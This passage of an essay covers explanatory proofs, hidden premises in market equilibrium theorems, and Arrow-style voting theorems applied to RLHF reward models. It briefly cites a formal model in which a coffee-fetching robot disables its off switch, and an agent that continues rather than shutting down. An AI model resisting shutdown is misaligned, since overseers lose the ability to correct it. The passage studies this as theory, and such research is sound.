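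In their version, Joachim Frans and Erik Weber instead imagine changing a geometrical figure, which is much easier to make sense of. D'Alessandro uses this version to restate Proclus's fifth-century complaint about Euclid's proof that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles. The proof extends one side and uses the angle this forms outside the triangle. But changing that outside angle doesn't change the sum, so the sum cannot depend on it.

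Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos define an explanatory proof as one that produces understanding, which they take to be a well-organized *schema*. A schema is a structure in long-term memory that lets a person handle many pieces of information as one. An explanatory proof would direct readers' attention to the important step, help them connect it with what they already know, and avoid overloading their working memory.

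D'Alessandro and Lehet argue that explanations and good schemas can occur separately. Typing any row, column or main diagonal of a calculator's keys from 1 to 9 forwards and then backwards, as in 123321, gives a number divisible by 37. The three digits are equally spaced, so they can be written a, a + d and a + 2d, and the six-digit number is 3 × 11 × 37 × (91a + 10d). This explains the pattern but teaches the reader almost nothing else. Conversely, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof that four colours suffice for any flat map drew on a century of organized knowledge, but a computer had to check a huge number of cases. The graph theorist Paul Seymour still wants to know the "real" reason four colours are enough. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) raises the same worry about proofs that succeed only because a machine can check cases faster than people.

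### What mathematicians judge

Most of this debate relies on philosophers' reactions to examples and remarks by individual mathematicians. Inglis and Andrew Aberdein collected more systematic evidence. In a 2015 study, they asked 255 mathematicians to recall a proof they had read recently and rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. Mathematicians tended to call a proof explanatory if they also found it useful, precise and not intricate. In 2016, 112 mathematicians rated a single proof on 20 adjectives and did not agree closely, but "explanatory" was not one of the adjectives.

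Mejía Ramos and colleagues set the easier task of comparing proofs in pairs, since people compare two things more reliably than they rate one. The nine proofs all showed that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. Thirty-eight mathematicians, 16 from Auckland and 22 from Rutgers, each judged 20 pairs, choosing the proof in each that better explained why the statement holds. To measure agreement, the researchers repeatedly split the judges into two random groups, scored the proofs separately from each group's choices and correlated the scores. The average correlation was 0.882 for Auckland, 0.910 for Rutgers and 0.947 for all 38 mathematicians, where 1 is perfect agreement.

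Some of the rankings contradicted what philosophers had said. A proof by contradiction scored 0.78 and a picture proof that cuts up a cube scored −1.97, though many philosophers had regarded proofs by contradiction as poor explanations and pictures as good ones. Under the study's statistical model, a judge would prefer the proof by contradiction about 94 per cent of the time. A single example of each kind is weak evidence about proofs of that kind, and D'Alessandro and Lehet point out that the picture proof was a laborious sequence of 15 annotated images.

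The difference between two versions of the same algebraic argument is harder to dismiss. A short prose version scored 1.52, the highest of the nine proofs, while a more detailed two-column version scored −0.18. The mathematics was the same, and the judges had been told not to consider how a particular audience might receive a proof. Either explanation depends partly on the reader, as Inglis and Mejía-Ramos hold, or the judges were partly rating how pleasant the proofs were to read. In the second case, their high agreement is weaker evidence about explanation than it seems. All nine proofs concerned elementary algebra, and the researchers suggest that agreement might be lower on specialized topics.

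An earlier study by Mejía-Ramos and colleagues found that, in their papers, mathematicians describe themselves as explaining things about half as often as physicists do. The study's word counts probably miss some cases. *Using Large Language Models to Study Mathematical Practice* (2025), which used Google's Gemini to search mathematics papers, found strong examples of concern with explanation in passages that never use the word "explanation" or related words.

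### Lakatos and the polyhedron formula

A failed proof can also explain something. Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) is a dialogue between a teacher and pupils about Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, solids with flat faces. The formula is that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

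1. Imagine that the polyhedron is a hollow rubber surface. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat. There is now one face fewer, so the total should be 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one by one. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and a corner. The total still stays the same.
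4. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The pupils then produce counterexamples. A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. One response is to redefine "polyhedron" so that these solids don't count, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. This keeps the formula true but doesn't explain why it fails for these solids.

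Lakatos preferred to ask which step each counterexample breaks. A picture frame with one face missing still cannot be stretched flat, so step 1 relied on a hidden premise. Adding that premise limits the theorem to solids that can be stretched flat once a face is removed. A small cube sitting in the middle of a larger cube's face breaks step 2. It gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 because the face around the small cube is a ring, and a single cut across a ring does not divide it into two pieces. Step 2 therefore needs the premise that faces have no holes. Before the proof, someone could believe Euler's formula without thinking about tunnels or rings. Economists found a hidden premise in a similar way when they proved that competitive markets are efficient.

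A pupil also points out that removing a triangle from the middle of the flat network takes away a face but no edge. Step 3 is therefore false as stated, even for a cube, although the formula still holds there. Removing triangles from the outside in a suitable order repairs the proof.

### Rav's oracle

Rav, in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), argued that mathematical knowledge resides in proofs more than in theorems. He imagined a computer called PYTHIAGORA that would instantly answer "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. (Church and Turing's results rule out such a machine, but the thought experiment doesn't require it to be possible.) If proofs only established truth, mathematicians with such a machine could stop writing them and spend their time on conjectures. Rav thought this would lose most of what proofs provide, including their methods and connections. *Mathematics in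 the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) notes that mathematicians routinely look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true, and warns that machine-certified proofs could multiply faster than human understanding. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, likewise holds that people ultimately look to mathematics for understanding.

PYTHIAGORA would answer "false" if asked whether Euler's formula holds for every polyhedron, but nobody would learn from this that tunnels and ring-shaped faces make the formula fail. If it confirmed that the coffee robot in Russell's model disables its off switch, an engineer would still not know what to change.

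### Varying a premise

A researcher with a theorem about AI systems can use a practical test of whether the proof explains it, without deciding which theory of explanation is right. The proof passes if a reader can see from it which premise the conclusion depends on and what changes when that premise is varied. The pairing proof passes because the reader can see that the result depends on equal spacing. The coffee robot's proof also passes. It assumes that tampering with the switch has no downside for the robot, and once tampering is riskier than leaving the switch alone, the robot leaves it alone. The proof of the four-colour theorem fails because no reader can tell from its many cases which property of flat maps makes four colours enough.

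The test resembles the counterfactual accounts but avoids their worst difficulty, which is having to imagine something impossible, such as 13 not being prime. The reader only has to replace 2 with 4, or risk-free tampering with risky tampering, and both alternatives are possible. Kasirzadeh and Lange also object that the ability to answer what-if questions does not correspond to explanatory power in mathematics. They may be right, but an engineer whose system differs from the model needs those answers whether or not they amount to an explanation.

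An empty theorem can easily pass a test of whether its proof explains it. In the short shutdown theorem, an agent carries on because carrying on is worth more than shutting down, and the reader can see at once what would happen if it were worth less. So the tests for relabeling still have to come first.

Passing the test also doesn't prove that the conclusion needs the premise. Lakatos's triangle in the middle of the network is a counterexample to a step of the proof but not to Euler's formula, whereas the picture frame is a counterexample to both. If a proof about AI agents assumes that they plan perfectly, deleting that assumption may invalidate the proof without making the conclusion false. To show that the conclusion depends on perfect planning, someone has to produce an agent that plans imperfectly and for which the conclusion is false.

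## Finding hidden premises: the theory of market equilibrium

Adam Smith claimed in 1776 that an "invisible hand" often leads a merchant who seeks only his own profit to serve the public as well, "an end which was no part of his intention". Vilks (2026), in *The Late and Tragic Triumph of an Economic Myth*, finds the phrase "invisible hand" only once in *The Wealth of Nations* but regards the idea as central to mainstream economics for more than 200 years. The idea combines two claims. The first is that prices can make the plans of millions of self-interested people fit together, so that buyers find what they want and sellers can sell what they bring. The second is that the outcome is good for everyone. Economists eventually proved a version of each claim, but the two proofs require different premises.

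### Counting equations

In the 1870s the economist Léon Walras wrote the first claim as a system of equations. With n goods, demand has to equal supply in each of n markets. Only relative prices matter, so n − 1 prices are unknown. Only n − 1 of the equations are independent, because if everyone spends exactly what they earn and all the other markets balance, the last one must balance too. There are as many independent equations as unknowns, but Walras had no conclusive argument that the equations have a solution.

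Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a solution that makes economic sense. Suppose a chair takes one plank and one hour of work, a table takes two planks and one hour, and a workshop has 10 planks and 4 hours. If the workshop must use all its planks and hours, we get two equations in two unknowns, and their only solution is six tables and minus two chairs.

Hans Neisser noticed in 1932 that a well-known simplified version of Walras's system could have negative solutions of this kind. Other economists repaired it by redefining "equilibrium" so that demand must not exceed supply, but supply may exceed demand if the good is free. In the workshop, 4 hours of work can use at most 8 planks, so some planks are always left over and their price is zero. Abraham Wald then proved that solutions exist in some special cases.

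### The existence theorem

The general proof came from Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*. They defined a *competitive equilibrium* as a set of prices, purchases and production plans that meets three conditions. Each consumer buys the best bundle of goods they can afford, each firm makes as much profit as it can, and no good is in short supply, with any surplus good free. Everyone treats prices as outside their control. An equilibrium exists under these premises, each of which has a job in the proof:

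- *No economies of scale.* A firm can do nothing, and if it can carry out two production plans it can carry out any mixture of them. This stops its output from jumping when a price changes slightly.
- *Limits on production.* Firms cannot make something from nothing or turn their products back into the original inputs, and nobody can work more than 24 hours a day. This keeps every feasible plan within finite bounds.
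- *Continuous preferences.* A tiny change in a bundle never causes a sudden change in how good it is.
- *A taste for mixtures*, or convexity. If a consumer prefers one bundle to another, they also prefer any mixture of the two to the worse one. This keeps a consumer's set of best choices in one piece.
- *No satisfaction.* There is always some bundle a consumer would like better, so everyone spends their whole income.
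- *Something of everything.* Each consumer could survive while selling a little of every good. This keeps what people can afford from changing abruptly when a price reaches zero.

Arrow and Debreu turned the economy into a game by adding an imaginary player who sets the prices. This player tries to maximize the total value of shortages, so it raises the price of any good that people want more of than exists. The proof then uses a rule that takes a list of every player's choices and replaces each choice with that player's best replies to the others. A *fixed point* is a list that the rule can leave unchanged because every player is already choosing as well as they can. John Nash had used a fixed-point theorem in 1950 to show that games have such points. HET Website's *Existence of Equilibrium* traces the theorem to Shizuo Kakutani, who had simplified earlier work by John von Neumann. The theorem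 requires choices that lie within bounds, best replies that form a single piece, and no sudden jumps. Most of the premises are there to meet these requirements.

The last step shows that a fixed point is an equilibrium. Because consumers spend all their income, the total value of shortages minus surpluses is zero. If any good were in short supply, the price-setting player could raise this total above zero by setting every other price to zero. But at a fixed point, that player has already made the total as large as possible, so no good is in short supply.

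### Three consumers with no equilibrium

We can test whether the theorem itself needs convexity, or only this proof of it does, by looking for an economy that lacks convexity and has no equilibrium. Suppose each consumer owns one unit of each of two goods and has the utility function x² + y². Two units of one good give such a person a utility of 4, while one unit of each gives only 2. Someone might, for example, prefer a fortnight at the sea or a fortnight in the mountains to a week in each.

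When the prices differ, everyone wants only the cheaper good, so any equilibrium must have equal prices. At equal prices, each consumer can afford two units and is happy with two of either good. With two consumers, one takes two units of the first good, the other takes two units of the second, and both markets balance.

With three consumers there are three units of each good, but each consumer demands either zero or two units of the first good. Total demand for it can therefore be 0, 2, 4 or 6, but never 3, so no prices make demand equal supply. Two of the consumers can still swap with each other, but the third is left with one unit of each good and no one to trade with. The example satisfies every premise of the theorem except the taste for mixtures, which shows that the theorem would be false without that premise.

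The mismatch becomes proportionally smaller as the economy grows. With 1,001 consumers, demand for each good can be 1,000 or 1,002 when the supply is 1,001, so the mismatch is about 0.1 per cent instead of a third. In the limit where each consumer is negligibly small, half of them can choose each good and the mismatch disappears. So for consumers in a large market, assuming convexity is mostly a mathematical convenience.

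Economies of scale are a more serious problem. Suppose a program costs 1,000 to write and 1 per copy to distribute. At any price above 1, a firm that takes the price as given wants to sell without limit. At a price of 1 or less, it would lose money, so it produces nothing. There is no price at which it would choose to supply 5,000 copies. Adding customers doesn't help, because the firm's supply still jumps from zero to unlimited, however large the market is. Quiggin (2003), admitting that he was oversimplifying, argued that the existence of an equilibrium mainly requires economies of scale to run out eventually. He thought even this implausible for activities such as spreading knowledge, but said that with the theorem, economists at least know "where to look for problems".

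### Someone with nothing to sell

Arrow and Debreu called the premise that everyone owns something of everything "clearly unrealistic". An example shows why they needed it. Ann owns a loaf of bread and a bottle of wine, and cares only about bread. Ben owns one bottle of wine and cares only about wine. If wine has a positive price, Ann sells hers and tries to buy more bread, but she already owns the only loaf. If wine is free, Ben wants an unlimited amount. So there is no equilibrium, even though both have convex preferences.

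Now suppose Ben is given a crumb, one hundredth of a loaf. Ann sells him her bottle for the crumb, the price of wine is 0.01 loaves, and both markets balance. The crumb matters because it gives Ben something to sell that keeps its value when the price of wine falls to zero.

Arrow and Debreu drew from this premise the principle that each person must own something, or be able to do some work, that has a positive price in equilibrium. Their second theorem replaces the unrealistic premise with the weaker one that everyone can do some kind of work that always adds to the output of something people want.

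Arrow and Debreu also described how this could fail. Suppose a country has 100 machines, each needing exactly one worker, and 150 people who will work for any positive wage because they are poor. At any positive wage, at least 50 of them can't find a job, and at a wage of zero nobody works. They connected this case with structural unemployment. Smith's slogan doesn't suggest that an economy might have no equilibrium because some people's work has no value to anyone.

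### Why an equilibrium is efficient

The second half of the slogan, that the outcome is good for everyone, became the *first welfare theorem*. "Good" here means *Pareto optimal*: nobody can gain without someone else losing. For the version in which no feasible alternative makes everyone better off, the proof takes a few lines:

1. Suppose some feasible alternative did make everyone better off. At the equilibrium prices, each person's new bundle must cost more than their income, or they would have bought it already.
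2. All the new bundles together therefore cost more than everyone's income together.
3. Total income is the value of what people own at the start plus the firms' profits. Firms are already making as much profit as they can at these prices, so no feasible collection of goods is worth more than total income.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so there is no such alternative.

The theorem does not require convexity. It holds for the two consumers with utility x² + y², whose preferences are not convex. Trade raises each consumer's utility from 2 to 4, and neither can then do better unless the other does worse.

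Geanakoplos, in *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to General Equilibrium*, says that earlier proofs relied on calculus and assumed that everyone consumes some of every good. Arrow saw the problem during a talk about housing, when he realized that most people live in one kind of house and consume none of the others. He and Debreu then independently found the short proof. Here formalization removed premises that people had wrongly thought necessary, rather than revealing hidden ones.

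The converse, the *second welfare theorem*, does need convexity. It states that a suitable redistribution of what people own can make any Pareto optimal outcome an equilibrium. Giving all six units in the three-consumer economy to one person is Pareto optimal, because any change would take something from that person. But it is not an equilibrium at any prices, because the owner would try to exchange all of one good for more of the other. Pareto optimality is also a weak definition of the common good, since it allows one person to own everything. Walras, whom Vilks quotes, admitted that his case for free competition "leaves the question of justice completely aside".

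### When markets are missing

Step 1 of the short proof also has a hidden premise, which is that anything that would make a person better off has a price. Suppose a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing and nobody can buy or sell the right to make smoke. The neighbours would be better off with less smoke even if they bought exactly the same things, so an improvement need not cost them more than their income, and the proof fails at step 1. Arrow later described pollution and similar problems as cases of missing markets.

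The same gap exists wherever people know different things or cannot insure against every risk. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, showed that some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off in such economies, which they took to include all real ones. A very small tax causes almost no loss from reduced trade, because people were nearly indifferent about the last unit they bought. Price changes balance, since buyers gain what sellers lose, and the government can compensate anyone who loses. The tax's remaining effect is on things without a price, such as the average quality of workers or the care people take. If it changes any of these, either the tax or the opposite subsidy is an improvement, unless the effects happen to cancel out.

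One of their examples is a tax on alcohol when drivers have insurance and so ignore part of the cost of accidents. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each drink causes 3 units of harm that the drinker does not pay for, and each unit of tax reduces consumption by 2 drinks. A tax of t prevents 6t of harm but causes t² in lost enjoyment. A tax of 0.1 therefore prevents 0.6 of harm for a loss of 0.01. The best tax is 3, where the net gain is 9.

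Greenwald and Stiglitz set aside whether a real government would choose the right tax. Their theorem also holds when the gains are very small. If the harm per drink were 0.3 instead of 3, the best tax would gain only 0.09, a hundredth as much. An economist can therefore know that a premise is false without knowing how much that matters.

### Many equilibria and no path to them

Arrow and Debreu did not investigate whether an economy has only one equilibrium or whether it would reach one. Walras had suggested that an economy would reach equilibrium if prices rose wherever there was a shortage and fell wherever there was a surplus. From 1958 onwards, Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proved that these price changes lead several kinds of economy to equilibrium, but in 1960 Herbert Scarf published examples of economies where they do not.

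Between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed that ordinary assumptions about consumers do not exclude the bad cases. Their results concern *excess demand*, the amount by which demand for a good exceeds supply at given prices. Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, proved that within some range of prices, any polynomial can be the excess demand for a good in an economy of consumers who maximize utility.

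Suppose the excess demand for a good with relative price p is −(p − 1)(p − 2)(p − 3). It is zero at prices of 1, 2 and 3, so there are three equilibria. At a price of 1.9 there is a surplus, and Walras's rule lowers the price to 1. At 2.1 there is a shortage, and the same rule raises it to 3. The equilibrium at 2 exists, but a market that starts at any other price never reaches it. With more than two goods, prices can also cycle forever.

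Such curves are possible because a higher price makes the people who own a good richer, and they may spend their gains on more of it. When consumers differ enough in what they own and like, these effects can give total demand almost any shape. Demand must still stay the same when every price doubles, and the total value of excess demand across all goods must still be zero. Neither restriction implies that the equilibrium is unique or stable.

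This weakens a popular use of the second welfare theorem, in which a government redistributes wealth and relies on the market to reach the desired allocation. Ackerman (1999), in *Still Dead After All These Years*, pointed out that this policy assumes the market will settle at the equilibrium the government intended. In the example above, a government aiming for a price of 3 would get a price of 1 if the market started at 1.9.

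Kirtchik and Boldyrev (2024), in *"Rise and Fall" of the Walrasian Program in Economics*, report that many economists took these results to mean that the theory could not make testable predictions about a whole economy. That goes a little too far, because the results describe how demand varies with prices while everyone's possessions stay the same. If an economist can also observe how equilibrium prices change when possessions change, the theory rules out some patterns.

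### Hahn and his critics

The economist Frank Hahn spent much of his career arguing that this theory was useful even though it did not describe the world. *Economic theory in an imperfect world* (Backhouse, 2020) explains that Hahn saw the purpose of theory as understanding, which he distinguished from prediction. The theorems state what would have to be true for the invisible hand to work, so economists can ask anyone who relies on it whether those things are true.

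Hahn used them this way in public. Milton Friedman had described a "natural" rate of unemployment as the level that Walras's equations would produce if they included the imperfections of real markets. Hahn and Robert Neild replied in *The Times* in 1980 that mathematical economists had shown that, even without the imperfections, those equations gave no reason to expect full employment. The following year they organized a letter from 364 economists, including Backhouse, telling Margaret Thatcher's government that its policy had no basis in economic theory.

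Hahn also pointed out that money has no function in the Arrow-Debreu model, because people can settle every trade at the start, including trades for future delivery. Money matters in real economies, so he thought that believing the model applied to them was a sign of not understanding it.

Backhouse reports that this did not persuade economists in Chicago, who thought the real world was close enough to perfect competition for the model to be a good approximation. Hahn could show that the premises were false, but the theorems don't measure how much is lost when those premises are only slightly false. As the alcohol tax shows, the loss may be large or negligible, and it takes data to find out which.

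Mark Blaug, a historian of economics, thought the subject had given up too much for this rigour. In *The Formalist Revolution of the 1950s* (2003), he compared the change in economics to the revolution that followed John Maynard Keynes's work in the 1930s. According to *Blaug versus Garegnani on the 'Formalist Revolution'* (2014), he considered the resulting theory sterile because it had stopped studying competition as a process. That paper agrees that the theory is sterile but blames its treatment of capital as a fixed list of machines and materials, not its mathematics. Blaug's complaint fits the existence proof well. The proof's imaginary price-setter doesn't describe how a shopkeeper sets prices, and a fixed-point theorem establishes that an equilibrium exists without showing how to reach it.

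Starting from the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu results, Alan Kirman argued in *The Intrinsic Limits of Modern Economic Theory* (1989) that there is no theoretical reason to assume a unique or stable equilibrium, mainly because people in the model choose independently. If their behaviour were more similar, or if they influenced each other, total demand might be less arbitrary. Kirman was looking for a missing premise, much like the pupils in Lakatos's dialogue on polyhedra. In *Complexity and Economic Policy* (2016), he still found that economists had assumed, but never proved, that people left to themselves will organize an economy into a satisfactory state.

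Hahn and Kirman are both right, but about different questions. If a competitive economy is in equilibrium and everyone could still be better off, the first welfare theorem implies that something people care about has no market, and an economist can look for it. Nobody could have inferred that from the slogan of the invisible hand, and it is equally useful to someone who dislikes markets. The theorem doesn't help in this way when the economy is out of equilibrium, because people may be out of work while prices cycle even if every market exists. Vilks concludes that economists had in effect refuted the invisible hand by about 1970. They had refuted the slogan in its unconditional form. Citing the welfare theorem to support that slogan uses a proof to lend authority to a claim it does not cover, which is close to what the economist Paul Romer later called "mathiness".

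## Showing that requirements conflict: voting theorems and learning from human preferences

An economy can have many Pareto optimal outcomes, and the welfare theorems do not help a society choose among them. Voting might. But in 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet noticed a problem with majority voting that needs only three voters and three options. From best to worst, they rank the options like this:

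- first voter: A, B, C
- second voter: B, C, A
- third voter: C, A, B

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each voter's own preferences are consistent. Whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred a specific alternative.

A cleverer voting rule might avoid this. In 1951, three years before his theorem with Debreu on markets, Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings breaks at least one of five plausible requirements. This is the best-known *impossibility theorem*, a proof that several requirements, each plausible, cannot all hold together. (Alignment researchers have since proved others, including one about agents that accept shutdown.)

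### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered rules that take everyone's rankings of three or more options and return one ranking for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists his requirements:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives an answer whatever rankings people have.
- *Social ordering*: the answer is a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
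- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: society's ranking of x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y, and not on where they put z.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single person whose strict preferences society always adopts.

One proof assumes the first four requirements and shows that there must be a dictator. A coalition is *decisive* if, whenever all its members rank one option above another, society does too, regardless of how everyone else ranks them.

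1. By weak Pareto, the coalition of everyone is decisive.
2. A coalition that gets its way on one pair against everyone else's opposition is decisive. Say it gets x above y. Let its members rank x, y, z in that order, and let everyone else put y above both x and z. Society puts x above y because the coalition gets its way, and y above z because everyone agrees, so it must put x above z. The outsiders could have had any view on x against z. By independence, the coalition therefore always gets its way on that pair too, and similar moves reach every other pair.
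3. Split a decisive coalition in two. The first part ranks x, y, z, the second y, z, x, and everyone outside the coalition z, x, y. These are Condorcet's three rankings. The whole coalition prefers y to z, so society does too. If society puts x above z, the first part has got its way alone. If it does not, it must put y above x, and the second part has got its way alone. By step 2, one of the two parts is decisive.
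4. Repeat step 3 until the decisive coalition has one member, who is a dictator.

### The ways out

A reader can see where this proof uses each requirement, and so what happens without it. The theorem therefore also serves as a list of requirements that could be dropped to avoid the conflict.

The first way out is to restrict people's preferences, since step 3 needs Condorcet's three rankings. Duncan Black showed that majorities never cycle if the options lie on a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Preferences over office temperatures of 18, 20 and 22 degrees might fit this pattern. With three options, the middle one is then nobody's last choice. In Condorcet's example every option is somebody's last choice, so the options can't be arranged on a line in this way. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau 2025) leaves this as an exercise.

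Another option is to compare how strong different people's preferences are. Arrow's rules take only rankings as input. If people's utilities were on a common scale, society could add them up, and the totals for x and y would not depend on z. But someone would have to measure how much each person cares. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) lists other inputs that researchers have studied since Arrow, such as approvals and grades.

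A third is to drop independence. The *Borda count* gives an option one point for every option below it on each ballot. Let three people rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. Head to head, A beats both B and C by three to two. But A scores 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 points, B scores 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C scores 2, so B wins. If C drops out, A wins by 3 points to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

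Society can also give up on having a ranking and draw lots, with each of Condorcet's options getting a one-third chance.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. Amartya Sen instead thought it showed that rankings alone carry too little information. The theorem supports Sen's reading better, because Riker's reading requires a reason to keep every other condition, and independence in particular is easy to doubt.

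In 1961 Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured that voting rules cannot in general stop people from gaining by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a precise version. If a rule picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either one voter dictates the result or some voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. In the Borda example, A's supporters can help A by falsely ranking B last. If one of them submits A, C, B, then A and B tie on 6 points. If two do, A wins by 6 to 5.

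### Arrow's theorem with the names changed

Developers train chatbots partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, which gives every response a score, and then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. They usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which a rater prefers x to y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). If the scores are equal, this probability is 50 per cent, and if x scores 1 point higher, it is 73 per cent.

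Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF by treating raters as voters and the AI's possible outputs as the options. The argument does not use the way RLHF combines comparisons. Replacing "raters" with "voters" and "outputs" with "options" gives Arrow's theorem again, and the new version rules out nothing that the original allowed. The result is therefore a relabeling of Arrow's theorem, although Arrow's theorem itself was not a relabeling.

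Mishra's translation back is also faulty. He concluded that no unique voting rule can train an AI while treating every rater equally, but the Borda count treats every rater equally. It violates independence, and Mishra gives no reason specific to AI for requiring independence. In his own example, 30 per cent of raters rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. He writes that the plurality rule selects output 1, but output 2 has the most first choices. He also misses that these rankings form a Condorcet cycle, in which 55 per cent prefer output 1 to output 2, 75 per cent prefer output 2 to output 3, and 70 per cent prefer output 3 to output 1.

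Mishra similarly used a theorem of Sen's, which shows that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give each of two people the final say over one private matter. He inferred that no AI trained with RLHF can suit every user, and granted that this "might seem obvious". *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Arrow-style theorems as "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF, which seems about right.

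His best recommendation is that developers publish their voting rule. The only justification this needs is that different rules can pick different winners. Developers would also find it hard to do, because nothing in the RLHF procedure looks like a voting rule.

### The voting rule inside RLHF

Raters may differ in ways the reward model has no information about, such as their income or their idea of a good answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the standard way of fitting a reward model then ranks responses by their Borda count.

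Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as their Borda counts, and trace its main step to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournaments. Fitting adjusts the scores until each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent, so the response with the higher actual average must get the higher score. That average is the Borda count, rescaled.

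Let the five voters from the Borda example be raters. The fitted scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, which give these predictions:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A's actual and predicted win rates both average 60 per cent. But the model wrongly predicts that B beats A, and training will push the chatbot towards B. B may be a good choice, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours widely acceptable responses over polarizing ones.

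A developer who has read only Arrow knows that the training method must break some requirement. The Borda result identifies independence as the one it breaks, and so shows which everyday decisions can change what the chatbot learns:

- Leaving C out of the comparisons makes A the winner.
- Adding a paraphrase of A that all five raters find slightly worse also makes A the winner, by 11 points to 9.
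- Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict, treating disagreement as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the rule to *Copeland's*, which counts the majority contests a response wins. A wins two, B one and C none.

None of these looks like a decision about whose preferences count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each response, so in practice the match with Borda count is only approximate.

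Siththaranjan and colleagues also asked whether RLHF finds the response with the highest average utility. They imagined a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grants less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grants and 20 per cent gain 10. Mentioning the grants then raises average utility by 1.2. If the 20 per cent gained only 1, it would lower the average by 0.6. Raters vote 80 to 20 against mentioning the grants in both cases, so no method that uses only their comparisons can get both right. RLHF does rank responses by average utility if the hidden differences between users are random noise that is similar for every response. The example breaks that condition because the grants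 matter far more to some users than to others.

The researchers then trained reward models on real comparisons, in which raters had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained on both kinds of comparison preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for harmlessness data alone and 52 per cent for helpfulness data alone. This is weak evidence for the Borda theorem, since almost any way of mixing the data would give a figure in between. But the analysis did suggest a remedy. Estimating a range of scores for each response and judging it by the low end cut the rate from 25 to 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

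Raters can also manipulate a Borda count, as A's supporters did. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show how much preventing this can worsen the trained policy. With k raters, any training method that never rewards dishonesty falls short of the best policy by at least (k − 1)/k in the worst case, and this minimum shortfall grows as raters are added. This result also borrows a voting theorem, but it adds a quantity that was not in the original.

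### When everyone agrees and the reward model does not

The Borda count at least respects unanimity. But a real reward model cannot set each response's score independently, because it computes scores from features of the text so that it can score responses nobody has rated. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of features. They proved that the standard fit can score one response above another even when every rater prefers the second.

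Their counterexample is easier to follow with names for the features. Three raters like length and politeness equally. Two like short responses and don't care about politeness. They compare three responses:

- a, with length 3 and politeness 2
- b, with length 2 and politeness 2
- c, with length 1 and politeness 1

The first three raters rank the responses a, b, c and the other two rank them c, b, a. Every comparison splits three to two, so the best fit spaces the scores evenly. Length is already evenly spaced, so it gets all the weight and politeness gets none. We then add a near-copy of each response, making the copy of c very slightly shorter and more polite by twice that amount. All five raters prefer this copy to c, but the reward model scores it lower because it is shorter and politeness has almost no weight. This error barely worsens the fit, since the two responses are nearly identical.

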